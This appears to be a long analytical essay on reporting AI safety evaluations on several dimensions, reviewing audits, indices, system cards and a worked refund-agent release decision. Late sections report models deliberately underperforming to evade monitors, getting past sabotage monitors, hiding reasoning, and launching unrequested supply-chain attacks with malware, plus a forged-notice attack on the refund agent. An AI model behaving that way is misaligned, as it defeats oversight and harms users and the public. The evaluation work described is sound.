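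Munda and Nardo recommend a family of rules that compare systems on each dimension separately and add up the weights of the dimensions on which each system does better. A weight can then properly represent importance, because the size of each win no longer matters. Ignoring size is a serious drawback for safety. Agent A wins because it does better on three of the four dimensions, and its total failure against attackers counts no more than a narrow loss would. Decision theorists call such rules non-compensatory because a large advantage on one dimension cannot make up for a loss on another, but they can still favour an agent that fails badly on one.

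### Sound systems that fail by chance

Separate gates give a sound system several chances to fail through bad luck. Suppose a sound refund agent has a 95% chance of passing each of four independent tests. Its chance of passing all four is:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

If a sound agent has a 95% chance of passing each of four independent tests, nearly one sound agent in five would fail at least one. With ten such tests, four in ten would. Fewer would fail if agents that pass one test are more likely to pass the others. For a sound agent to have a 95% chance of passing all four independent tests, it needs about a 98.7% chance of passing each.

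The shop could let an agent retake any test it failed. This would raise a sound agent's chance of passing all four to about 99%, but it would also help bad agents. An agent with a serious weakness that has a 10% chance of passing the relevant test by luck would have a 19% chance with a second try. Larger tests are better because they can reduce both the failure of sound agents and the passing of bad ones, but they cost more.

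A gate needs a large test sample to provide real assurance. Lonkar recommends comparing each threshold with the upper end of the confidence interval for the error rate, because seeing no errors does not mean that there are none. To show with 95% confidence that errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, a tester needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error. If the tester wants 95% confidence in four such claims together, a standard correction requires 98.75% confidence in each, which takes about 4,380 error-free cases per gate. Cases that resemble one another, such as invoices from the same supplier, provide less information than independent ones, so the tester would need more of them.

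Reynolds abandoned a set of pass-or-fail gates for a planned study because noise would also have biased the results they accepted. The gates would have accepted a result only if the lower end of its confidence interval was above a fixed value. Results are most likely to pass such a gate when chance has pushed them upwards, so the accepted ones would exaggerate the true effect on average. Reynolds plans to estimate one pooled effect instead. The study's gates were for research claims, and a release gate can still reject bad systems. But the shop should expect an agent that barely passed to do somewhat worse in use than in the test.

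Averages are less affected by noise. If four tests have independent errors of the same size, the mean of their results has half the error of any one of them. This helps when an assessor wants to rank systems that are all acceptable, but a composite can still be too imprecise to rank a few models, as the very wide interval around Gringras's reliability estimate shows.

### The best case for one number

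Most people won't read four tables of results. The OECD handbook lists ease of interpretation, tracking of progress over time and public accountability among the benefits of composite scores. A minister or journalist can notice that a company's score has fallen from 80 to 65, but may miss a drop in one of 40 separate measures.

A fixed formula also makes selective reporting harder. A developer with 20 test results can put the best five in its announcement and the rest in an appendix. If a published formula requires all 20, the developer has to supply the bad results or explain why it has no score.

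Most importantly, somebody has to make the trade-offs even without a single score. A manager who looks at four findings and picks Agent B has weighed them, perhaps inconsistently and without telling anyone how. With a formula, people who might object to the weights can at least see them. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) argues that choosing the most trustworthy model requires reducing many results to one score. It criticises a safety leaderboard for sorting models by a plain average, which ignores what users care about, and proposes a score based on users' preferences instead.

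The EU dashboard shows what an open trade-off can look like. It combines a safety score s with a capability score c, on the reasoning that the same harmful tendency may be more dangerous in a more capable model:

score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

The user sets w, which determines how much capability counts against a model. Suppose one model scores 90 for safety and 50 for capability, and another scores 70 and 20. With w at 0, the first model leads 90 to 70. At 0.5, the second leads by about 75 to 67. The order changes when w reaches about 0.35, so two people who disagree about the ranking can check whether they disagree about how much capability matters.

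These are good arguments, and the OECD concludes that a composite can still be valid without an objective way to choose weights, provided the whole process is transparent. It recommends recalculating the score under different weights and methods. For Agents A and B, an honest evaluator would report that A leads only if resistance to attack has a weight below 0.30. The composite would then be useful, because a manager who read this would probably ask what was wrong with A's resistance to attack.

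### Reporting every score under a declared rule

Most of those benefits don't require an average. An assessor can publish a vector, which is the full list of scores in a fixed order, along with a verdict rule declared before testing. The fixed list prevents selective reporting because readers can see when a score is missing. The declared rule exposes value judgements, so anyone can object that a fraud limit is too high. The headline can still be short, such as "Fails on resistance to attack", which is a few words longer than "0.75" but shows the shop what to fix.

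The vector is less convenient for a buyer comparing 50 products, because a list of passes and failures cannot rank them. A composite can rank the products that pass, as Lonkar suggests. Some organisations already publish both. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, gives each system an overall grade and a separate grade for each category of hazard. The separate grades are needed because the overall grade pools every response. If a system gave unsafe responses in 0.9% of cases in one of ten equally sized categories and none in the others, its overall rate would be 0.09%. That is low enough for the top grade of "Excellent", but the one bad category would not earn that grade.

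*Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a metric for whether the records of a safety test are complete enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim is about. The metric scores eight properties, including what the agent did, who authorised it and what a monitoring system could observe. Each score is the share of the required evidence that the records contain and link to that decision. The metric combines all eight scores with the lowest one.

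Reconstructing a permission, for example, requires records of the action requested, the verdict, the rule applied and the authority behind it. If the shop's log shows only that the agent requested a $350 refund, it has one of the four items and scores 0.25. If the evidence for the other seven properties is complete, the mean is 0.91, but the log still doesn't support the shop's claim that an employee approved the refund. Solozobov's headline figure is the lowest score among the properties the claim depends on, here 0.25. All eight scores are reported with that figure, and with the mean whenever it is given.

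Taking the minimum works better here than for safety scores in general, because all eight scores use the same unit, the share of required evidence present. It is also right to ignore the higher scores, since a complete record of the monitoring system's inputs cannot show who approved a payment. The scores still contain a hidden weighting, because each missing item within a property counts the same, although a missing approval verdict may matter much more than a missing reference to the rule.

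So far, the case for the metric rests mostly on arguments about its design. Solozobov's released software uses 12 checks and a score that behaves more like a mean than the proposed minimum, and the paper does not show that the two are equivalent. Scores ranged from 0.458 to 0.833 across four sets of records. The software also lists the missing items that prevent a favourable verdict, so a user who reads past the score can still see that an approval is missing.

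## How published assessments report several dimensions

Several organisations publish safety assessments with more than one result, although none of those discussed here uses the four properties as its headings. To compare them, a reader needs to know whether the assessor examined a model, a system or a company, which of the four properties the results cover, who took the measurements, and how the assessor combined them. These choices affect the results. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, ranks third of nine companies in one assessment and seventh of the same nine in another.

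### An audit of ten models from public figures

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and added an audit of ten language models. For the audit, they collected figures from developers' reports and independent benchmarks instead of running their own tests. They put each figure on a scale from 0 to 1, reversing attack success rates so that higher is always better, and marked estimated scores with asterisks.

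| Model | Capability | Robustness, 1 attempt | Robustness, 100 attempts | Resistance to sycophancy | Privacy | Transparency | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 0.87* | 0.80* | 0.22* | 0.72* | 0.45* | 0.33 | 0.33 |
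| Kimi K2 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.91* | 0.72* | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.42* | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 | 0.89* | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.90* | 0.74* | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.40* | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.88* | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Capability scores range only from 0.86 to 0.92, while robustness after 100 attack attempts ranges from 0.15 to 0.52. The models' ranking also depends heavily on the measure. Llama 4 ranks first and Claude Opus 4.5 fourth on robustness after 100 attempts, but Claude ranks first on governance (the average of transparency and auditability) with 0.835, and Llama 4 ranks fourth with 0.50. Claude also scores higher than Llama 4 on robustness after a single attempt, 0.95 to 0.84, so which of the two is more robust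 depends on the number of attempts.

Ulurmak and Kurban also calculate a composite score whose values match a plain average of the six indicators other than capability. The four models that only their developers can run average about 0.66, compared with about 0.50 for the six whose weights anyone can download. Transparency and auditability make up a third of the composite but account for more than half of that gap. Treating the composite as a measure of how the models behave would therefore exaggerate the difference between the two groups. This is one reason Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, behaviour and governance separately.

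The audit illustrates a way of reporting but cannot rank the models, because 13 of its 70 basic scores are estimates and the others come from tests with different prompts, judges and attack budgets. In a second table, which lists the source of each score, Ulurmak and Kurban label 27 scores as estimates. These include eight of the ten scores for 100 attempts, and the other two, Claude's 0.37 and DeepSeek's 0.15, are published results. They label Llama 4's 0.52, the best score for 100 attempts, as an estimate in the table of sources but not in the table of scores. They explain that the two tables record different things, but a buyer still can't tell from them whether anyone attacked Llama 4 100 times.

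Ulurmak and Kurban warn against using the result of one attempt to infer the result of many. If attempts were independent, Claude's score of 0.95 for one attempt would imply a score of about 0.006 for 100, but its published score for 100 is 0.37. The attempts may not have been independent, or the two tests may not have been comparable.

The audit covers exploitability and one part of governance compliance, what the developer discloses. It does not measure behavioural stability, or technical robustness in the sense of coping with faults. The sycophancy score does not measure behavioural stability either, because a model can flatter people consistently.

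### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and the summer 2026 index is its fourth. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded each company from A to F in six domains. Each expert could decide how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged their grades and keeps the individual grades confidential.

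| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
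| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

The nine companies scored lowest on existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could threaten humanity, and six of them failed it. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause development on their own if their models approach dangerous thresholds.

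Like Stelling and colleagues' study of twelve companies' safety frameworks, the index is mainly evidence about how a developer behaves. A buyer can use it to judge how far to trust the developer's test results and promises, but not to determine whether a particular system is safe, partly because one company sells many systems. Anthropic's C+ would apply equally to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, despite their different safeguards. Both also came out after the index's deadline for evidence.

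The domain grades also combine very different indicators. The "Current harms" domain covers results from four sets of model benchmarks, but also watermarking, user privacy, responses to serious incidents and military use. A company could therefore lose marks for its defence contracts even if its chatbot resisted every attack. The experts chose their own weights, so readers can't infer the benchmark results from the grade. Other indicators are even less related to how any system behaves, such as whether the company answered the institute's survey or endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence.

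A low grade can also mean that there was little to assess. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have published no safety framework. This is evidence about their openness, but it is almost no help in estimating how often an attacker could get a refund agent built on one of their models to pay out.

### Mean and worst-case scores for 18 models

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, but does not specify which tests count as good evidence. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, from September 2026, describes a public attempt to fill this gap. The researchers sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the four risks that the Act's Code of Practice prioritises: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They then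 tested 18 models.

The researchers first gave each model an item in its original form. This version did not count towards the score because it might have been in the model's training data. They then varied the item in four ways: paraphrasing it, switching between formal and casual language, presenting the request differently (for example, as a question about how to do something), and asking the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they placed the request in a simulated workplace with instructions, documents and some pressure to finish the task.

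The dashboard can average all these versions or use only the lowest score for each item. The table shows seven of the 18 models, on a scale where 100 is safest.

| Model | Original items | Four variations | Workplace scenario | Mean score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 93.2 | 89.9 | 73.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.9 | 79.3 | 88.1 | 83.7 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4 | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
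| Gemma 4 31B | 79.4 | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 81.2 | 80.3 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 72.1 | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 16.2 |

Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.7 Flash have almost the same mean score, at about 72. In the worst case, Gemma and Qwen score about 50 and Llama scores 36. Across all 18 models, worst-case scores are 15 to 37 points lower than mean scores.

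Scoring models by their worst case instead of their mean hardly affects the ranking, as no model moves by more than two places. The choice therefore matters most to someone who applies a pass mark. If a regulator required a score of 70, 13 of the 18 models would pass on the mean but only two on the worst case.

Random failures lower the worst-case score even when a model isn't sensitive to wording. If a model gives a safe answer 90% of the time and fails at random, its mean score would be 90. But its chance of giving safe answers to all five versions of an item is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so its worst-case score would be about 59. The pipeline records one score for each version, so it can't distinguish sensitivity to wording from instability. Running each version several times would help. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a mean of 90 and a worst-case score of 73, above the 59 expected from random failures, which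 suggests that its failures are concentrated on particular items.

The separate columns for each stage show that the four variations changed the average by less than four points for every model. The workplace scenario lowered DeepSeek V4 Pro's score from 72.1 to 51.5, a robustness ratio of 0.71, while the same kind of scenario raised the scores of both Claude models.

But the scenarios can change the model's instructions as well as the setting. In one published example, the generated instructions tell the model to work "without external compliance or ethical constraints", although the researchers had told the program that wrote the scenarios to leave out rules of conduct. If a model misbehaves under such instructions, the unfamiliar workplace is not the only explanation.

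The researchers checked their assumptions that altered items still tested the same harm and that the two language models grading many of the answers were reliable. A person compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 83% still tested the same harm, but only half of the 16 paraphrases and changes of tone for manipulation did. The models' agreement with human graders was 0.78 and 0.79, compared with 0.82 between the two people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes a large bias unlikely, but the comparison covered fewer than 100 responses. The grading models came from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models also had the five highest mean scores.

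The pipeline mainly provides evidence of how well models maintain safe behaviour under rewording and in a new setting. It tests models, not finished products, and does not include an attacker who studies each refusal and tries again. The researchers say the dashboard does not certify legal compliance, but some people who see the scores may miss that warning. In a small survey, 20 of 21 users said they understood what a score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

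The dashboard also grades the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index by combining results for each company's models. Both rankings put Anthropic first, OpenAI second, DeepSeek eighth and Mistral last. The rank correlation between them is 0.75, so a company's general conduct appears to be some guide to how its models score. But xAI is seventh in the index and third on the dashboard, a fraction of a point ahead of Z.ai, while Meta is fourth in the index and seventh on the dashboard. The correlation is weak evidence of a general rule, because it covers only nine companies and the index already includes some benchmark results.

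### The same models under ordinary, adversarial and compliance tests

Ma, Wang and colleagues, an academic team, published *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* in January 2026. They ran several kinds of test on the same models, which avoids much of the guesswork in audits that rely on other people's figures. The table shows the text results for five models as percentages, where higher is safer.

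| Model | Ordinary benchmarks | Adversarial tests | Compliance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 54.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1 | 41.2 | 73.5 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1 | 31.4 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2 | 33.4 | 77.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6 | 46.4 | 46.0 |

GPT-5.2 ranks first in every column, so one model can lead on all three kinds of safety. The other models' ranks vary between columns. Qwen3-VL comes second on compliance but fourth under attack, while Grok 4.1 Fast comes last on compliance and second under attack. A buyer who used the compliance score to judge exploitability would choose Qwen3-VL over Grok and get the model on which attacks succeeded more often.

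The scores themselves matter as much as their order. Even GPT-5.2 failed nearly half of the adversarial tests on text. When the tests combined text with images, it scored 97.2% under attack, higher than its 92.1% on the ordinary image benchmarks. The attacks were established jailbreaks, which the model may have recognised. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo attacked GPT-5.2, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% over several turns of conversation.

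The written summary by Ma, Wang and colleagues is less reliable than their numbers. They write that Grok is last or near-last on every dimension, although it came second in the adversarial tests on text. They also give Grok the same score, 45.97%, for compliance and for safety across 18 languages. The language figure is probably a copying error, because they rank Doubao fifth out of five on that test with a higher score, 51.75%.

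The choice of tools could also have affected the comparison. The team used a Qwen model to remove easy prompts from three of the five ordinary benchmarks, which may have left prompts unusually hard for Qwen3-VL. The team used another Qwen model to judge most of the answers.

"Compliance" also has a narrow meaning here, covering how a model responds but not what its developer or operator does. The tests draw on the EU's AI Act, guidance from the US standards agency NIST, and FEAT, a set of principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency.

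### What a developer's own system card reports

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports separate findings for several areas and, in some of them, compares the model with a threshold. For example, it concludes that Opus 5.5 could help someone make known chemical or biological weapons but does not meet Anthropic's threshold for help with new ones. These assessments are evidence of governance compliance because Anthropic has committed to making them, but they do not show whether its thresholds are set at the right level.

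The Opus 5.5 card is most informative on exploitability. Anthropic reports that the model did at least as well as its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic also reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It has temporarily made its cyber filters more cautious while it works on reducing false alarms, so users may have more requests wrongly refused.

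On behavioural stability, the card reports how average behaviour changed from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. The newer version gave harmless responses to single requests slightly less often, mainly when the requests were about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it handled requests about biological weapons better and those about surveillance and influence operations worse. These averages do not measure how much each version's behaviour varies between identical runs.

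*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, states that the model got the best scores to date on the company's automated behavioural audit, which runs thousands of simulated scenarios. The announcement's main claims omit a less favourable result that Anthropic reports in the card. When working as an agent without the extra safeguards used in Anthropic's products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. The results can both be true because the audit mainly tests for misconduct by the model, such as exceeding its limits, while the agent test measures its willingness to help a user who wants to cause harm.

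Those agent results also describe the model without its usual protection, though customers would usually use the protected system. Protection can make a large difference. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when a product feature called Auto Mode screened incoming text and blocked dangerous actions. Without that feature, the attack success rate was 3.7%, worse than the 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5. The percentages probably count attempts rather than scenarios, since 0.93% falls between one scenario out of 129 (0.78%) and two (1.55%). If the scenarios were independent, no successes in 129 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%.

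The main safety claims in the announcement cover the behavioural audit, irreversible actions, staying within limits and prompt injection, but not technical robustness. Even if they did, the shop would still have to test its own scaffold. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has a heading "Robustness Evaluations", but the tests under it are for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design among the organisations that tested Opus 5.5 before its release. It writes in the card that external testing supported its conclusion that the model is far from replacing its research staff. This does not confirm the other findings, such as the cyber results, which come from internal tests.

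For the risk that the model pursues harmful goals of its own, the card relies on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which dates from August, before Opus 5.5 came out. Anthropic writes in the card that the risk of catastrophe "remains" low. One limitation listed in the report is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, which matters for judging whether the model behaves the same way when it isn't being watched. The risk rating had been lower in July, when Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as "very low". A reader who saw only the September card could miss that the company had become less confident.

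### Missing results and bad results

If an agent falls for most attacks in testing, the shop needs a better defence, but if nobody has attacked it, the shop needs a test. Published comparisons often fail to distinguish missing results from poor ones. Replacing a missing result with an estimate can make an untested model look strong, as with Llama 4's 0.52, while treating it as a failure can make the model look weak.

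A missing document is evidence about a developer's openness, but missing data on attacks leaves a model's resistance unknown. Treating missing data as reassuring would reward developers for testing less, since a company that published a poor result would look worse than one that never ran the test. Ulurmak and Kurban add that outsiders can attack downloadable models in ways that are impossible with closed ones, so a longer list of known flaws in a downloadable model may partly reflect more thorough testing.

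The table applies this distinction to one or two examples from each assessment. "Poor" means a system scored below half the maximum or a company received an F. This standard is rough, and scores in different rows are not comparable.

| Assessment and example | Technical robustness | Governance compliance | Behavioural stability | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-model audit: Claude Opus 4.5 | Not measured | Disclosure only: 0.835 | Not measured | Measured and poor: 0.37 after 100 attempts |
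| Ten-model audit: Llama 4 | Not measured | Disclosure only, partly estimated: 0.50 | Not measured | Not measured at 100 attempts: 0.52 is an estimate |
| Company index: xAI | No separate grade | Company practices measured and poor: F | No separate grade | No separate grade |
| EU risk dashboard: DeepSeek V4 Pro | Measured and poor: 30.8 in the worst case | Not measured | Not measured separately | Not measured against an adaptive attacker |
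| January model tests: Qwen3-VL | Languages only: 64.0% | Model's responses only: 77.1% | Not measured | Measured and poor: 33.4% |
| System card: Claude Opus 5.5 | No headline result | Developer's own threshold assessments | Average changes since Opus 5: mixed | Prompt injection: equal to or better than Opus 5 |

Behavioural stability has the least evidence, and no row shows how often the system gives different answers to the same request. This is one of the easier gaps to fill because it needs no new benchmark. Rabanser and colleagues measured stability by running existing tasks five times, and the existing items in the dashboard and the January tests could be rerun in the same way.

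## From separate findings to a release decision

The shop's managers must decide whether to deploy the refund agent, but they have separate findings on four properties. They can decide without averaging these findings if they start from the claim that the agent is fit to deploy and treat any one of several failures as enough to defeat it. The procedure has five steps.

1. State the claim, including the system, its use, its users and the period.
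2. List the properties whose failure would defeat the claim.
3. Set a gate for each of those properties before testing.
4. Check whether each result passes its gate, and whether the evidence is strong enough to rely on.
5. Release the system if it passes every gate, narrow the claim if a smaller one would pass, and otherwise refuse.

To be released, the agent has to meet a minimum standard on each of four properties: robustness, compliance, stability and resistance to exploitation. An excellent result on one can't make up for a failure on another, so nobody has to decide how much extra robustness would offset a given loss to fraud.

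An organisation needs to set its release criteria before testing, because managers who choose a limit after seeing the results can pick one that the agent happens to meet. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that under established standards, an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, before it identifies or measures any risks. The paper also warns that emerging safety practices for the most advanced AI often depart from established risk management and may even undermine it.

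### The weakest necessary evidence

For the fourth step, Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, propose a rule about how much a test in a controlled environment can support. They grade the evidence on up to fifteen dimensions, such as containment and reproducibility, as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The assessor picks out the dimensions whose failure would by itself invalidate the argument for the claim, and then:

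support for the claim = the lowest grade among its necessary dimensions

One of their examples is an agent that completes most of its tasks on imitation websites with imitation tools. The records are complete and the tests are repeatable, so the evidence on both dimensions is strong. But nobody has tested whether permission controls would restrain the agent on real accounts, so there is no evidence of containment to support a claim that it is safe to use with real accounts. Running another thousand imitation tasks would not change this. The tests do support the smaller claim that the agent completes tasks with the authority it had in the test.

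Every dimension uses the same four grades, so taking the minimum avoids the risk of comparing scores on different scales. However, the grades describe only the evidence about an agent, and an assessor can have strong evidence that an agent is easy to defraud, so the fourth step also requires the result itself to pass.

The rule depends on which dimensions are listed as necessary. An assessor who wants to approve a system could leave out a dimension that might block approval, so Singh and colleagues require the list to follow from an analysis of hazards and attackers, with a reason for each choice. They also accept that strong grades on every dimension do not prove a system safe, because problems can arise from how its parts interact. They illustrate the rule with worked examples but have not tested whether it helps assessors make better decisions.

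*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) covers the organisation around the agent in more detail. It separates behaviour under test, the quality of the agent's instructions and other context, compliance, and governance. Compliance means that the agent and its use satisfy the rules. Governance means that someone owns the agent, approved its scope, monitors it and can return to an earlier version. An organisation can satisfy every rule on paper and still have nobody able to switch the agent off outside working hours, so it makes sense to give the two separate release gates even though both belong under governance compliance.

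Bousetouane combines the four parts into one score with a geometric mean, but certain findings override it. A prohibited use, a critical safety failure or an unresolved governance problem keeps the score below the level needed for release, and missing evidence on any required part also blocks release. Each system is rated blocked, not ready, ready with caveats or ready. These rules would work just as well without the average. Bousetouane reports that the score separated riskier from safer configurations in tests on healthcare and finance. He works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software calculates the score, so independent testing would be useful.

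### The refund agent paying unaided

The numbers in this example are invented. The shop's first claim is that, from 1 March to 31 May, the agent, with its current model, instructions and tools, can pay customers refunds of up to $200 without an employee's approval. Larger refunds need approval, and the payment service limits unapproved refunds to a total of $2,000 a day.

| Property | Gate | Result | Verdict |
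|---|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness | Accuracy falls by no more than 2 points when 20% of payment requests time out | Fell by 0.8 points, with a 95% interval reaching 1.6 | Pass |
| Governance compliance: rules | Fewer than 0.5% of refunds above $200 lack a logged approval | None in 600 test cases | Pass |
| Governance compliance: control | A named manager can stop all payments within five minutes | Stopped in two minutes in a drill | Pass |
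| Behavioural stability | No more than 2% of claims get a different decision in five identical runs | 9 of 1,000 claims, with a 95% interval reaching 1.7% | Pass |
| Exploitability | Five testers with 500 messages each obtain no more than $100 a day | $1,980 on each of two days | Fail |

One tester wrote a paragraph, styled as a courier's loss notice, that got a $180 refund almost every time. The tester got 11 refunds with it on the first day before the daily limit stopped the payments, and another 11 on the second. A fraudster who did the same every day would cost the shop almost $60,000 a month.

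The shop should refuse this claim. The good results on the other gates would not recover the money, and the stability result partly explains why the attack kept working.

### The refund agent with an employee's approval

The shop then considers a narrower claim, in which the agent assesses refund requests but an employee must approve every payment. It keeps the model and its instructions unchanged and has the payment service hold each refund until then. This is a different system, because its permissions and the people operating it have changed, but some of the old results still apply.

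| Earlier result | Does it carry over? | What the shop has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in assessing claims | Yes, because the model receives the same claims and instructions | Nothing new |
| Payments during time-outs | No | Whether the agent mistakes a held payment for a failed one and requests it again |
| Logged approvals | Partly | Whether the log stays complete at 120 approvals a day instead of 40 |
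| Ability to stop payments | Yes, if the same control stops approved payments | A short drill to confirm this |
| Same decision on the same claim | For the agent's recommendation only | Whether different employees decide the same claim alike |
| Resistance to fraud | No | The whole attack test, with testers trying to fool both the agent and the employee |

The human check needs its own evidence that it works. Singh and colleagues make this point about robots, where adding a safety device does not automatically improve the grade. A device that depends on the same sensor as the robot can fail at the same moment for the same reason.

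The shop finds an equivalent problem in its first trial. Employees see only the agent's summary of each claim, which presents the forged loss notice as fact, and they approve 31 of 40 forged claims. The shop then adds the parcel's tracking record to the approval screen, taken directly from the courier and not from anything the customer sent. With this change, the system passes the $100 gate in a new two-day test. The testers obtain one wrongful refund of $85, for a parcel the courier had mistakenly listed as lost, and can't repeat it.

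If the other repeated tests also pass, the shop can release the agent on these terms until 31 May. At two minutes per refund, 120 approvals take four hours of an employee's day. The shop could cut this to 24 minutes by allowing 12 seconds each, but the attack test would no longer apply, because the employees in it had time to read the tracking record.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose the shop also runs 300 ordinary claims through the agent and the approval step and finds no wrongful payment. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)^300. The chance drops to 5% when:

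p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. At 120 refunds a day, a 1% failure rate would still mean more than one wrongful payment a day. A single failure in the 300 trials would have raised the upper bound to about 1.6%.

The trials need to be independent. If the 300 claims are ten versions each of 30 stories, and all versions of a story succeed or fail together, the shop has only 30 independent trials and the upper bound is 9.5%. The claims also need to represent the ones the agent will handle. Trials on claims from a quiet week in March are poor evidence of how the agent will perform in the week before Christmas.

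Even a perfect sample of ordinary claims is weak evidence of how the system will handle an adversary, who chooses what to send. A flaw that only one ordinary claim in 1,000 would trigger has a 74% chance of going undetected in all 300 trials, but a fraudster who found it could use it every time.

The 300 trials therefore provide evidence about accidental errors, but the exploitability gate requires testing by people who are trying to break the system. Those testers may miss the best attack, so the shop should also keep some limits that hold even when a fraudster fools both the agent and the employee, such as a maximum number of refunds per delivery address.

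### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

OpenAI made two decisions in September 2026 that resemble the last step of this procedure. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI's rules for models at this level require safeguards even during development, and call for further development to stop until the company has specified safeguards of a Critical standard. Any claim that such a model is safe to release therefore depends on these safeguards, though reaching the level does not by itself forbid release.

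Before launching Astra, OpenAI announced that it would limit the model's advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers at first, and later extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Everyone else would get the model without those functions.

The separate findings on Astra in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) are mixed. Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But it was harder to monitor. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks.

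OpenAI responded by monitoring all external use of Astra that involves tools. The protection this gives depends on what the monitor reads, because Astra has become better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. More reassuringly, Forkast reports from the system card that monitoring based on actions alone worked better for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's overview doesn't give a level of monitorability below which the company would have withheld the model, so readers can't tell whether the monitorability finding was tested against a release threshold or weighed against the improvements.

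On 28 September, after the release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a study of how often models launch attacks that nobody asked for. Vanguard reports that, in simulations, Astra did so significantly more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5. Forkast reports that Astra succeeded at supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people will install. It wrote malicious code, invented identities and placed malware in software repositories.

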